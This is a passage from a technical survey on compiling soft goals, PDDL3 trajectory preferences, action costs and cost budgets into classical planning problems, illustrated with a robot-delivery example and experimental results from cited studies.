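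This growth would occur without the compilation too, because a million unrelated numbers have no short description in any language. Real preferences usually have more structure. For example, the owner values the four combinations of vase and door at 0, 3, 10 and 18, and three formulas with values 10, 3 and 5 reproduce those numbers. If value depends only on single fluents and pairs of fluents, 20 fluents need at most 210 formulas.

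### Preferences on an action's preconditions

PDDL3 also lets a modeller attach a preference to an action's preconditions. The plan incurs the penalty each time it applies the action in a state where the preferred condition fails. In one transport domain from the 2006 planning competition, trucks should not drive away from a place while certain goods there are ready to load. Each early departure adds a penalty of 10, so a truck that leaves early on three trips adds 30. A soft goal cannot express this, since the final state does not show how many times the truck left early.

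In *YochanPS*, Benton, Kambhampati and Do replace the drive action with two versions. One requires that none of these goods be waiting and has no extra cost. The other omits that requirement and costs 10 more. An action with $k$ preferences needs $2^k$ versions, one for each subset, because its total penalty depends on which conditions fail, but a STRIPS action has one fixed cost. For example, if an action has three preferences with penalties of 10, 4 and 1, the total may be any of eight amounts from 0 to 15. The compiler therefore writes eight versions, each requiring a different subset of the conditions and adding the penalties for the rest to its cost. Ten preferences on one action give 1,024 versions.

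The higher-cost versions remain applicable even when all the conditions hold, so a planner could choose one and count the cost of a violation that did not occur. Benton and colleagues considered preventing this by adding the negations of the omitted conditions as preconditions. They decided against it because negating a conjunction produces a disjunction, and removing disjunctions could multiply the actions again. They relied instead on the planner SapaPS, which always chooses the lowest-cost applicable version. They reported that the number of added actions seemed manageable in practice.

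For preferences on goals, Benton and colleagues used an action that requires the preferred condition and adds a fluent recording that the plan has satisfied it. Every ordinary action deletes that fluent. The robot could still record that the vase is intact before driving through it, but driving would delete the record. This fixes the flaw in Keyder and Geffner's 2007 version without separate modes, but it adds a deletion to every ordinary action for each goal preference. The new fluents still have values, so the resulting problem still has soft goals, and removing them requires the collect and forgo construction.

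### Recording what happened during a plan

Suppose the owner wants the study door to stay closed all the time, and still values this at 3. Plan C opens the door and shuts it again, so its final state is the same as if the door had never moved. Because the preference is about the sequence of states, the compiler has to record the relevant part of that history in the state (here, whether the door has been opened).

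The door preference needs only one new fluent, "door has been open", which is false at the start. The compiler adds it to the add list of every action that deletes "door closed", and no action deletes it, so it stays true even after the door is shut. The trajectory preference "the door is always closed" then becomes a soft goal that "door has been open" is false in the final state. When this preference replaces the old one, plans B and C both incur the penalty of 3, so after compilation plan B costs 12 and plan C costs 14. Plan B is now the best plan because shutting the door no longer avoids the penalty.

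A preference about order needs more memory. Suppose the robot should ring a bell at some time before it enters the study. The compiler can add two fluents, "bell has rung" and "entered unannounced", which start false and stay true once they become true. Ringing the bell makes "bell has rung" true. Entering the study has a conditional effect that makes "entered unannounced" true if "bell has rung" is false. If the robot rings and then enters, "entered unannounced" stays false and the plan satisfies the preference. If it enters first, "entered unannounced" becomes true, and the plan violates the preference even if the robot rings the bell later.

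An automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, can hold the same information. This one has three states: "no bell yet", "bell has rung" and "entered unannounced". It starts in "no bell yet" and moves to "bell has rung" if the robot rings the bell, or to "entered unannounced" if the robot enters the study first. Once in either of these two later states, it stays there. The plan satisfies the preference if the automaton finishes in "bell has rung" or in "no bell yet", since in the latter case the robot never entered the study.

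### Automata for any temporal preference

Automata are general because an algorithm can turn any formula of linear temporal logic over finite sequences into an automaton. This logic describes sequences of states with operators such as "next", "always" and "until". *A heuristic search approach to planning with temporally extended preferences* (Baier, Bacchus and McIlraith, 2009) used such automata to handle a rich class of trajectory preferences. Its planner, HPlan-P, updates the automata during search, whenever it reaches a new state. HPlan-P achieved "distinguished performance" in the 2006 competition's track for qualitative preferences, but an ordinary planner would need code changes to use the method.

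Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel moved the automaton updates into the planning problem in *Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning* (2018). They add a variable for each preference that holds its automaton's current state, and give every action conditional effects that change this variable according to the automaton's rules. Conditional effects test the state before an action, so the automaton is always one step behind the plan, and an artificial action at the end updates the automaton for the last state. A final action then adds the penalty for each preference whose automaton has finished in a non-accepting state. The cost of that action depends on the state, and splitting it into steps of fixed cost gives essentially Keyder and Geffner's end, collect and forgo actions.

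In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The standard algorithm first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may be in several states at once and can be exponentially larger than the formula. Wright and colleagues need a deterministic one, which is always in exactly one state, and converting to it can cause a second exponential increase. The automaton for the bell preference has only three states, but a preference with a time limit needs extra states to count steps. For the preference that something be clean at some time after the first step, Wright and colleagues' automaton has three states, one of which is used only to get past that step. Later times need longer chains of such states.

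Wright and colleagues' construction, like Keyder and Geffner's, adds all penalties at the end. They also tried a version that adds the penalty as soon as an automaton leaves a satisfactory state and removes it when the automaton returns. This preserves the best plans but needs actions with negative costs, which few planners support. With the simplest heuristic, which gives the search almost no guidance, the proportion of problems solved rose from 8 to 39 percent in one domain and fell from 35 to 21 percent in another.

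If the costs are shifted upward to remove the negative ones, an optimal plan is no longer guaranteed. The shifted version adds a cost for every step that an automaton spends in an unsatisfactory state. Suppose a plan can satisfy a preference worth 10 only after several steps. That plan incurs a cost of 10 repeatedly on the way, while an empty plan incurs it once. If the problem has no hard goals, the empty plan becomes the best compiled plan even when satisfying the preference would be worthwhile.

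### Keeping the record without automata

Ordinary fluents can replace automata if the compiler supports only a fixed list of preference types. *Planning with Always Preferences by Compilation into STRIPS with Action Costs* (Ceriani and Gerevini, 2015) does this for "always" preferences. The compilation sorts actions by their effect on each preference. Suppose the preference is that, at all times, the door is closed or the heater is off. Switching off the heater is safe. An action that opens the door and switches on the heater violates the preference. Opening the door alone is a threat, because it violates the preference only if the heater is already on.

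An action that threatens $k$ preferences may break any subset of them. Writing a separate version for each subset would again give $2^k$ versions, which is over a million when $k$ is 20. Ceriani and Gerevini instead split the action into a chain of $k$ steps, each dealing with one preference. Every step has two versions, one for when the preference survives and one for when it fails, and only one of them can be applied in a given state. This takes $2k$ actions, or 40 in the same example. A fluent called *pause* blocks all other actions until the chain is complete. The first step has the original action's cost and the last one produces its original effects, so the world does not change halfway through the checks. The plan becomes longer, with 20 steps in place of one.

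Ceriani and Gerevini tested their method on 60 problems from three competition domains, to which they had added more "always" preferences. The ordinary planners LAMA and Mercury solved 59 and 58 of the compiled problems. LPRPG-P, a planner built for preferences, solved 56 of the originals, and HPlan-P solved 21. Plan quality was more mixed. On the largest trucking problem, Ceriani and Gerevini report that LAMA satisfied 77 percent of the 99 "always" preferences but none of the 17 soft goals, while LPRPG-P satisfied 51 percent of the "always" preferences and 47 percent of the soft goals. LAMA's plan scored higher because every preference had a value of 1 and actions were free, but a user who cared mostly about the final state might have preferred LPRPG-P's.

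*On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) extended the approach to all PDDL3 trajectory preferences that do not mention explicit times. Each preference needs at most two fluents to record the history. In the table, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are conditions on a single state.

| Preference | Meaning | What the fluents record |
|---|---|---|
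| always $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds in every state | *violated* becomes true for good when $\varphi$ fails |
| sometime $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds in at least one state | *violated* starts true and becomes false for good when $\varphi$ holds |
| sometime-before $\varphi, \psi$ | if $\varphi$ holds, $\psi$ held in an earlier state | *seen* becomes true when $\psi$ holds; *violated* becomes true if $\varphi$ holds before that |
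| at-most-once $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds during one unbroken stretch at most | *seen* becomes true when $\varphi$ first holds; *violated* becomes true if $\varphi$ returns after a gap |
| sometime-after $\varphi, \psi$ | if $\varphi$ holds, $\psi$ holds then or later | *violated* becomes true when $\varphi$ holds without $\psi$, and false when $\psi$ holds |

At the end of the plan, the collect action requires *violated* to be false and the forgo action requires it to be true. For "sometime-after", *violated* can change more than once during the plan. If the robot should close the door sometime after opening it, *violated* is true while the door is open and false once the robot closes it. Plan C satisfies this preference and plan B does not.

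Percassi and Gerevini's compiler also adds conditional effects only to actions that can affect a preference, and it fits the conditions to each action's preconditions and effects. Wright and colleagues' compiler adds the same conditional effects to every action. Planners limited to STRIPS and action costs cannot handle conditional effects, so Percassi and Gerevini then remove them with a version of Nebel's method, which lengthens the plans. An older way of removing them keeps the plans at their original length but can need exponentially many actions.

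Percassi and Gerevini compared the two methods on optimal planning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with two standard heuristics. The "blind" heuristic only distinguishes goal states from other states, while $h^{max}$ estimates the remaining cost.

| Domain | Wright and colleagues, blind | Percassi and Gerevini, blind | Wright and colleagues, $h^{max}$ | Percassi and Gerevini, $h^{max}$ |
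|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 25 | 57 | 29 | 45 |
| Rovers | 17 | 24 | 21 | 25 |
| Trucks | 19 | 24 | 23 | 25 |

The two teams used different random samples of preferences, so small gaps between their results mean little. But the gap in the storage domain is large, and Percassi and Gerevini had a slower computer and half the time limit.

For satisficing planners, Percassi and Gerevini used all 100 problems from the 2006 track for qualitative preferences. They scored each plan by dividing the best known cost by the plan's cost, so a planner that matched the best known cost on every problem would score 100. A version of LAMA with extra support for soft goals scored 78.5 on the compiled problems. LPRPG-P scored 69.8 on the originals, lower than five of the seven ordinary planners. The modified LAMA's advantage came from the trajectory preferences. It scored 88.9 when only the "always" preferences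 counted, compared with 52.5 for LPRPG-P. On the plain soft goals, LPRPG-P was slightly ahead, with 70.5 against 66.9. In a purchasing and transport domain where soft goals carried most of the value, LPRPG-P scored 18.7 out of 20 and no ordinary planner reached 10.

### Formulas that look backwards

More recent work keeps much of the generality of temporal logic without building an automaton. Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2023), use formulas that refer only to the present and the past. Their basic operators are "yesterday", written $Y$, which refers to the previous state, and "since", written $S$. The formula $\varphi_1\,S\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ held at some point and $\varphi_1$ has held in every state after it. A planner can evaluate it from the current state and one remembered fact:

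$$\varphi_1\,S\,\varphi_2 \;\equiv\; \varphi_2 \vee \big(\varphi_1 \wedge Y(\varphi_1\,S\,\varphi_2)\big).$$

The formula "$\varphi_1$ since $\varphi_2$" is true if $\varphi_2$ holds now, or if $\varphi_1$ holds now and the formula was already true one step ago. The compiler therefore adds a fluent for each "since" or "yesterday" in a preference and updates these fluents at every action. In the bell example, the preference is "whenever the robot is in the study, the bell had rung by the previous state". The number of new fluents grows only linearly with the length of the formula, and the plan needs no extra steps. However, the planner must support conditional effects and derived facts (facts computed from other fluents in each state).

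Backward-looking logic can express everything that forward-looking logic can, but the best known translations between them take triply exponential time, so a modeller gains most by writing the formula in backward-looking logic from the start. This is easy for the common cases, and Bonassi and colleagues give direct translations of PDDL3's main trajectory operators.

With LAMA, the method solved 122 of 152 problems with hard goals. An earlier compilation that can grow exponentially solved 80, and one that stays small but adds synchronizing steps to the plan solved 48. On one set of problems, those steps made up 94 percent of the actions in the longer plans. The same encoding should also work for preferences, because it reduces the whole formula to one fact that is true or false when the plan ends. Collect and forgo actions can test that fact, as long as they do not update the "yesterday" fluents,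 which would extend the history.

### Numbers, deadlines and many objects

Some preferences involve quantities or time limits, such as an aircraft always keeping a certain amount of fuel. *Dealing with Numeric and Metric Time Constraints in PDDL3* (Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala, 2024) compiles both kinds into numeric planning, where states contain numbers as well as fluents. For time limits, it adds a clock, $\tau$, which every action increases by 1. "The door closes within 7 steps" then becomes "at some time the door is closed and $\tau \le 7$", so a single number replaces the chain of automaton states otherwise needed to count steps.

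The compiler handles numeric conditions by regression, which works out what must hold before an action for a condition to hold after it. If $x$ must always stay above 10 and an action reduces $x$ by 2, $x$ must be above 12 before the action. Bonassi and colleagues treat "always" as a hard requirement, so they make $x > 12$ a precondition of the action. For a preference, the action would stay available, and a conditional effect would record a violation if the action is applied when $x$ is 12 or less.

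On 512 problems with hard requirements, the better of Bonassi and colleagues' compilations solved 351, while OPTIC, the best planner with built-in support for such requirements, solved 71. Part of the improvement came from leaving out irrelevant checks, since a simpler version that added checks to every action solved 289. Their compilation did worse than the planner MIPS-XXL in two domains that consisted mostly of true-or-false facts. In one of them, it solved 12 problems and MIPS-XXL solved 25.

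The compiled problem still contains numbers, so a planner limited to fluents and action costs cannot use it. If every number has a finite range, a further compilation can remove the numbers while increasing the problem's size only polynomially and leaving plan length unchanged. In *Towards Practical Classical Planning Compilations of Numeric Planning*, Bonassi, Percassi and Scala describe this result as well known in theory, but say its practical usefulness was still unclear when they began their study.

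Compiled problems also grow with the number of objects, because many compilers first write out every action for every combination of objects. In a version of the blocks world where a robot can lift a tower of two blocks, 100 blocks give 9,900 lifting actions, one for each ordered pair, before the compiler handles any trajectory requirements. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by compiling the general description of the action. When an action puts some block $b$ on the table and a requirement concerns block $b_1$, the compiler adds the test $b = b_1$ instead of a separate action for each block. The compiled problems are orders of magnitude smaller, and a leading planner performs competitively on them. These methods, too, are for hard requirements, but they record the history with the same kind of fluents that Percassi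 and Gerevini use for preferences.

Writing these formulas is hard for people who do not know temporal logic. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) presents a system in which users state temporal goals in ordinary language and a language model helps translate them into formulas. The system builds on earlier algorithms that use compilation to find which goals conflict. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but cooking and the match both take up the evening. Dropping either one resolves the conflict, and the parent can choose between them without first assigning numerical values to the goals.

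## Removing the action costs as well

Keyder and Geffner's compilation removes the soft goals but keeps the action costs. For planners that ignore costs, the compiler has to build the trade-off between the soft goals' values and the action costs into the goal.

Aghighi and Jonsson remove the action costs for the yes-or-no question of whether any plan has a net benefit of at least $K$. Their compiler encodes a running total in the state, and the compiled problem has a plan only if this total can end at the required value. All the goals are hard, and the planner can ignore costs because the running total includes them.

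### The running total

The running total is a counter that starts at $M$, the combined value of all the soft goals. Each ordinary action subtracts its cost from the counter. After the last ordinary action, each soft goal that holds adds its value. A plan $\pi$ therefore brings the counter to

$$M - c(\pi) + \sum_{p\,:\,\pi \models p} u(p) = M + u(\pi),$$

and its net benefit is at least $K$ exactly when the counter reaches $M + K$ or more.

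The counter starts at $M$ because a plan's costs are subtracted before any value is added, and the counter cannot hold negative numbers. A plan that costs more than $M$ would take it below zero, but the value of such a plan could never make up for its cost.

A hard goal can fix each digit of the counter, so it can require a value of exactly 15, but it can't directly require "15 or more". Aghighi and Jonsson therefore add free subtractions, which lower the counter by 1 and change nothing else. A plan can then end at exactly 15 only if its counter would have ended at 15 or more without the subtractions.

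For the robot, $M$ is 13. If the owner asks for a net benefit of at least 2, the target is 15.

| Plan | Start | After the ordinary actions | After the soft goals | Can it end at 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 9 | 9 | no |
| B | 13 | 4 | 14 | no |
| C | 13 | 2 | 15 | yes |

Plan C reaches the target without any free subtractions. Each final figure equals $2M$ (26) minus the plan's cost in Keyder and Geffner's compiled problem, so both methods involve the same calculation.

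Aghighi and Jonsson's problems have no hard goals, so in their version the robot could do nothing, finish with 26 on the counter and count down to 15 in eleven steps. To keep the delivery compulsory, the compiler must add "cup delivered" to the compiled goal. It may also have to raise the counter's starting value. If the only way to deliver the cup cost 20, a starting value of 13 would be too low. The counter would have to start at 20 or more, with the target raised by the same amount as the starting value.

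### Arithmetic with ordinary actions

The planner has no built-in arithmetic, so the compiler has to express addition and subtraction as actions on true-or-false variables, one for each binary digit. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) gives a simple counter that needs one action per digit to count upwards. The action for a digit requires that digit to be 0 and all the lower ones to be 1. It sets the digit to 1 and the lower ones to 0, so 00111 becomes 01000 in one step. Aghighi and Jonsson's free subtractions are the same actions in reverse.

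Costs are usually larger than 1, and subtracting them one unit at a time would make plans very long. The compiler instead writes each cost as a sum of powers of two and adds actions that subtract each power in one step. A cost of 11 is 8 + 2 + 1, so it takes three subtractions. A set of "downward trigger" variables records which powers of two the plan still has to subtract.

Suppose that the robot has carried out plan B and now shuts the door at a cost of 2, which turns plan B into plan C. The counter stands at 4, or 00100 in binary. The original action becomes three steps:

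1. A starting action checks that the robot can shut the door, records that this action is in progress, and switches on the trigger for 2.
2. A counter action subtracts 2. The digit for 2 is 0, so the action borrows from the digit for 4, changing 00100 to 00010, and switches off the trigger.
3. A finishing action checks that every trigger is off, and only then makes "door closed" true.

This order prevents the robot from shutting the door without first subtracting the action's cost from the counter. If the counter held only 1, no counter action could subtract 2, so the trigger would stay on and the door would stay open. No other ordinary action can start while one is in progress, so the planner cannot mix up the costs of two actions.

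Each soft goal has one action, used at the end of the plan, that requires the goal to hold, marks it as counted and triggers the addition of its value to a counter. After the first soft goal is counted, no ordinary action can start, as in Keyder and Geffner's end mode. No forgo action is needed, because a missed soft goal adds nothing to the counter.

### How much larger the problem becomes

Aghighi and Jonsson wanted to add as little as possible to the original problem. With $V$ for the original variables, $A$ for the actions and $G$ for the soft goals, the compiled problem has

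$$|V| + 3m + \log|A| + |G|$$

variables in total, where $m$ is the number of digits in the counter, about $\log M + 1$. The logarithms are to base 2, rounded to whole numbers. The term $3m$ covers the counter, the downward triggers and a matching set of upward triggers. The term $\log|A|$ covers a binary code for the action in progress, and $|G|$ covers the marks on the soft goals.

The robot's counter needs five binary digits, because it may have to hold 26. With 100 possible actions, the compiler would add about 24 variables: 15 for the counter and triggers, seven for the action code and two for the soft goals. Multiplying every value and cost by 1,000 would add only ten digits, or 30 variables. Doubling the number of actions would add one variable. Only the marks, one for each soft goal, grow in direct proportion to anything in the original problem. Aghighi and Jonsson's notation lets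 a precondition require a variable to be 0. Plain STRIPS does not, so each new variable would also need a complement, which at most doubles the number of added variables.

Plans also get longer. An ordinary action becomes at most $m + 2$ steps, a modest increase, but each free subtraction removes only 1, so a plan that beats its threshold by 5,000 must end with 5,000 of them. A compiler could avoid this by also allowing free subtractions of 2, 4, 8 and so on. No plan would then need more than $m$ free subtractions.

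Longer plans are hard to avoid in plain STRIPS. *On the Compilability of Bounded Numeric Planning* (Gigante and Scala, 2023) proves that no compiler to plain STRIPS can in general remove numbers with a limited range without lengthening plans. The compilation that leaves plan length unchanged relies on conditional effects and on conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

The number of variables is a poor guide to how many states a planner must search. Each extra digit can double the number of states, although Aghighi and Jonsson expected the search space to grow only moderately. An ordinary search with costs can keep the lowest-cost route to each arrangement of the world and discard the rest. In the compiled problem, the same arrangement is a different state when the counter is at 4 than when it is at 3. The state with 4 is always at least as good, but a planner that has no special method for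 handling the counter must explore both.

### One threshold at a time

Keyder and Geffner's version preserves the exact difference in net benefit between any two plans, while Aghighi and Jonsson's preserves only which plans meet the threshold. If $K$ is 1, the target is 14. Plan B reaches it exactly and plan C reaches it after one free subtraction, so nothing in the compiled problem favors C, and the planner may well return B, which has fewer steps. If $K$ is 3, the compiled problem has no plan, so the planner returns nothing even though the robot could deliver the cup with plan C.

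This is enough for an owner who only wants to know whether a job is worth doing. To find the best plan, a program has to solve the compiled problem repeatedly with different thresholds. Only the target digits change between runs, so the program needs to compile the actions and the starting state just once.

Binary search keeps the number of runs small by testing a threshold near the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the program starts with plan A, which has a net benefit of −4, and an upper bound of 13 on the net benefit of any plan.

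| Threshold $K$ | Answer | Range left for the best net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | no plan | −4 to 4 |
| 1 | plan B | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | no plan | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | plan C | 2 |

The program can also calculate each plan's net benefit, which may narrow the range further. If the planner had returned plan C at the threshold of 1, the program would have needed only one more run, at 3. A range of a million whole numbers takes at most 20 runs. The method needs whole numbers, but a modeller can first multiply fractional values and costs by a common factor.

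Halving the range is not always the fastest strategy, because some runs may be much harder than others. A planner can answer "yes" as soon as it finds one suitable plan, but to answer "no" it must rule out every plan. To prove that C is the best plan, the planner must show that no plan reaches a net benefit of 3. If it runs out of time at $K = 3$, C is the best plan found so far, but a better one may exist.

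A "no" is also harder to check than a plan. Anyone can verify a plan by going through its steps, but a bug could make the planner miss a plan without any sign. A certificate of optimality lets a separate program check a "no", but *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes this kind of certification as "still in its infancy".

In *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, Helmert and Schindler (2026) translate a planning problem into a circuit that stores the cost so far in a binary counter. A plan below a given cost exists if the circuit can reach a certain state, and not otherwise. Existing tools for checking computer hardware can determine whether it can and certify the answer. At a 2024 competition for such tools, a separate checker found that 21 of the certificates were invalid.

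### Evidence from related encodings

Aghighi and Jonsson left experiments to future work. They were especially interested in finding lowest-cost plans with planners that ignore costs. Later tests of related compilations give some idea of how well this might work, although none used soft goals.

Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, tested the difficult last step of the search, proving that no cheaper plan exists. After finding a plan of cost $x$, they compiled the question of whether a cheaper one exists into a problem without costs to minimise. Their compilation uses one fluent for each possible cost from 0 to $x - 1$, whereas a binary counter would use one for each digit. It also copies each action for every cost level at which adding the action's cost keeps the total below $x$.

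An ordinary planner found optimal plans for 549 of 1,190 competition problems in which every action costs 1. Two searches on the compiled versions, using different heuristics, produced certificates for 292 and 339 of these problems. Some of the drop occurred because the searches had to write certificates as well as find the answers. But a rival method that kept the costs and reasoned about them directly also wrote certificates, and on a larger set that included other costs, it succeeded for 88 and 82 percent of the problems that the corresponding ordinary planners had solved.

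An example from Mugdan and colleagues shows why the compiled problem can be much harder. A planner must turn on $n$ lights, each with its own switch. In the original problem, a strong heuristic called LM-cut gives the exact remaining cost, and the search examines only $n$ states before it finds the plan. In the compiled problem, the planner must find a plan with fewer than $n$ steps. No such plan exists, but LM-cut detects a dead end only when $n - 1$ lights are on and no further action is possible. With 20 lights, the search must examine more than a million states.

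A binary counter can make heuristics inaccurate in a similar way. Many heuristics are calculated as if a fact stays true once it becomes true. If the robot's counter starts at 13 and the target is 15, two free subtractions take it through 01101, 01100 and 01011. Each digit of 01111 appears in the right place in at least one of these numbers, so under that assumption the counter seems to have reached 15 by counting down. The heuristic then doesn't guide the planner toward protecting the vase, although the goal still rules out any plan that falls short of the target.

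Bonassi and colleagues tested binary numbers more broadly in their 2025 study of numeric planning. They compiled 280 numeric problems into several encodings for the ordinary planner LAMA. With one fluent per possible value, LAMA solved 96. With a plain binary encoding it solved only 92, because the formulas for carrying digits became very long. It solved 117 when the binary encoding computed the carries through derived facts. The best planner with built-in support for numbers solved 208.

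The gap was much smaller on the 120 problems with at least as many true-or-false facts as numbers, where the best encoding solved 74 and the best numeric planner solved 86. A soft-goal problem with a single counter belongs in this group, which is encouraging for Aghighi and Jonsson's idea. However, these runs stopped at the first plan they found. When Bonassi and colleagues asked for optimal plans across all 280 problems, the best encoding solved 23 and a specialised numeric planner solved 86. They consider this comparison only indicative, because the number of digits can affect which plan is optimal.

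*Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) looks for actions to drop from an existing plan. It adapts a compilation that originally produced an ordinary planning problem, but uses a planning language that directly supports a cost limit and values for facts, so the planner handles these numbers.

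## Soft goals under a fixed budget

Net benefit puts the value of goals and the cost of actions on one scale, but many planning problems have no such scale. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover with a drone that can photograph two places. The photographs have values of 10 and 15. Taking both would use 24 units of battery charge, but the battery holds only 20, so the best plan takes only the more valuable photograph and uses 18. Mission staff have to value the photographs against each other, but not against battery charge.

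Oversubscription planning ranks the plans within a budget $b$ only by the value of their final states. Suppose plans A, B and C are the robot's only ways of delivering the cup. A budget of 10 rules out plan C, and plan B is best because it earns 10 while plan A earns nothing. With a budget of 8, only plan A remains. The robot then drives through the vase even if the vase is worth 1,000, because no plan that saves it costs less than 9.

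Under a budget, the scale of the values doesn't affect which plan is best. If the owner divided both values by 10, the vase would be worth 1 and the closed door 0.3. Plan A would then have the highest net benefit, but plan B would still be the best plan within a budget of 10. Unspent budget has no value either. If the budget were 100 and a fourth plan, costing 95, led to a final state worth 14, it would beat plan C, although it costs 84 more for one extra unit of value.

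### Four kinds of planning problem

Domshlak and Mirkis classify planning problems by how strictly they treat a plan's cost and the value of its final state. If $s_\pi$ is the state in which plan $\pi$ ends, they measure the plan's quality in one of two ways:

$$Q^{+}(\pi) = u(s_\pi) - c(\pi), \qquad Q^{b}(\pi) = \begin{cases} u(s_\pi) & \text{if } c(\pi) \le b \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

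The value function $u$ may be restricted too. In the stricter case, all states that satisfy the goal have the same value and all others have value $-\infty$, so a plan has to reach the goal. Combining the two choices gives four models. With a budget of 10, the robot's problem has a different answer in each.

| | Cost counts against a plan | Cost must stay within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Final states differ in value** | net-benefit planning: C | oversubscription planning: B |
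| **Final state must satisfy the goal** | classical planning: A | cost-bounded planning: A or B |

In the bottom row, the only goal is to deliver the cup. The lowest-cost delivery is best in classical planning, while any delivery within the budget is acceptable in cost-bounded planning. In the top row, the vase and door also count, but delivery is still required because a final state without the cup in the study has a value of $-\infty$.

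### Budgets and exchange rates

A modeller might try to imitate a budget by choosing an exchange rate between value and cost. Let $w$ be the number of units of cost that one unit of value is worth, and rank the plans by $w$ times their value minus their cost. This works for the robot's original values. Plan B beats plan A when $10w - 9 > -4$, so $w$ must be above 1/2. It beats plan C when $10w - 9 > 13w - 11$, so $w$ must be below 2/3. At $w = 0.6$, plans A, B and C score −4, −3 and −3.2, and Keyder and Geffner's compilation would return plan B if the modeller first multiplied both values by 0.6.

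Now suppose that the vase is worth 6 and the closed door 7.

| Plan | Value | Cost | Score at rate $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | $-4$ |
| B | 6 | 9 | $6w - 9$ |
| C | 13 | 11 | $13w - 11$ |

With a budget of 10, plan B is still the best. But it needs a rate above 5/6 to beat plan A and below 2/7 to beat plan C, so no exchange rate gives it the highest score. Plan A scores highest at rates below 7/13, and plan C at rates above that. Moving from A to B costs 5 and gains 6, while moving from B to C costs 2 and gains 7. Any rate that makes the first move worthwhile makes the second even more worthwhile, so only a hard limit on cost can make the robot choose B.

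The modeller could still get plan B from a net-benefit planner by setting the value of the closed door to 0. But to know that this is the right change, the modeller must already know that the robot doesn't have the budget to shut the door, which is part of what the planner is supposed to compute.

### One destination or many

Domshlak and Mirkis point out that finding a single shortest path solves three of the four kinds of problem. For cost-bounded planning, a planner can find the lowest-cost plan and compare its cost with the budget. For net benefit, the extra edges at the end of the graph are weighted by the value that a plan misses.

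Those edges cannot enforce a budget, because the length of a final edge depends only on the state where it starts. If the ordinary edges keep their costs, the search trades cost against value, as in net-benefit planning. If the ordinary edges have length zero, the search ignores cost and returns plan C whatever the budget. Domshlak and Mirkis conclude that oversubscription planning "does not appear to be reducible" to one shortest path. In their account, a planner has to find the shortest paths to all states with some value, drop the states whose paths exceed the budget, and pick the most valuable of the rest.

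In their example, a truck at location A can drive to B and then to C, but not back. Two packages are at B, each worth 1 if it reaches C, and every action costs 1. Delivering one package takes four actions and delivering both takes six. With a budget of 4, the truck can deliver either package but not both. A planner that finds a plan delivering one package must still rule out a plan that delivers both before it can stop.

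Domshlak and Mirkis use branch-and-bound to plan for soft goals under a fixed budget. The planner stores the best final state found so far. For each partial plan, it calculates an upper limit on the value achievable with the remaining budget, and it abandons the partial plan if that limit is no higher than the value of the stored state.

Their argument applies to a graph whose nodes are the original states. If each node also recorded the remaining budget, a single shortest path would be enough again. Aghighi and Jonsson's binary counter could keep that record if it started at the budget, and the planner would then minimize only the cost of the forgo actions. The drawbacks would again be more states to search and longer plans.

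Researchers have not settled how compactly such a rewriting can be done. In *Symbolic Search for Oversubscription Planning*, Speck and Katz (2021) wrote that there is "no simple reduction" to classical planning with a single objective, and a year later Speck called the compilability of oversubscription planning an open question. One reason to expect difficulty is that Katz and Mirkis found severely restricted problems that are still hard with a budget, although some easy cases of classical planning stay easy with net benefit.

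### Two costs for every action

Katz, Keyder and colleagues (2019), in *Oversubscription Planning as Classical Planning with Multiple Cost Functions*, remove the values but keep the budget by giving every action a primary and a secondary cost. The planner minimizes total primary cost while keeping total secondary cost within the budget. One of their two constructions reuses Keyder and Geffner's accounting actions.

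| Action | Primary cost | Secondary cost |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary action $a$ | 0 | $c(a)$ |
| $collect(p)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $forgo(p)$ | $u(p)$ | 0 |

The primary cost of a plan is therefore the value it misses, and the secondary cost is the amount of budget it uses. With the original values of 10 and 3, plan A has a primary cost of 13 and a secondary cost of 4. Plan B has costs of 3 and 9, and plan C has costs of 0 and 11. A budget of 10 excludes plan C, and B has the lower primary cost of the remaining two. Katz and colleagues prove that, once the accounting steps are removed, the best plans are always the same as in the original problem.

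Their version also handles facts with more than two possible outcomes. If the vase could end up intact, chipped or broken, with values of 10, 4 and 0, the three accounting actions would have primary costs of 0, 6 and 10. Each cost is the highest possible value minus the value of the actual outcome.

The second construction adds no actions or fluents. Instead, the primary cost of each ordinary action is the amount by which it lowers the value of the state:

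$$C_0(a) = u(\text{state before } a) - u(\text{state after } a).$$

Driving through the vase has a primary cost of 10, opening the door costs 3, and shutting it costs −3. The intermediate values cancel along any plan, leaving the value of the initial state minus that of the final state. Plan C opens and shuts the door, so its primary cost is 3 − 3 = 0.

This version needs a planner that can handle negative costs. If an action changes something valuable, its preconditions must also specify the state of that thing beforehand. For example, driving through the middle of the hall breaks the vase only the first time, so the same movement would need a different cost once the vase is broken. Katz and colleagues had to rewrite some actions to meet this requirement, and such rewriting can greatly increase the number of states.

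No public set of test problems existed for oversubscription planning, so Katz and colleagues built one from past planning competitions. They gave each original goal a value of 10 and a random 5 percent of all facts a value between 1 and 5. They set the budget at 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the cost of the best known plan for the original goals.

Katz and colleagues first tested several heuristics from classical planning in a branch-and-bound search, with disappointing results. A "blind" version, which always assumes that the full value is still achievable, solved 27 to 51 more problems than the best of them at every budget level.

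### Estimates that include the budget

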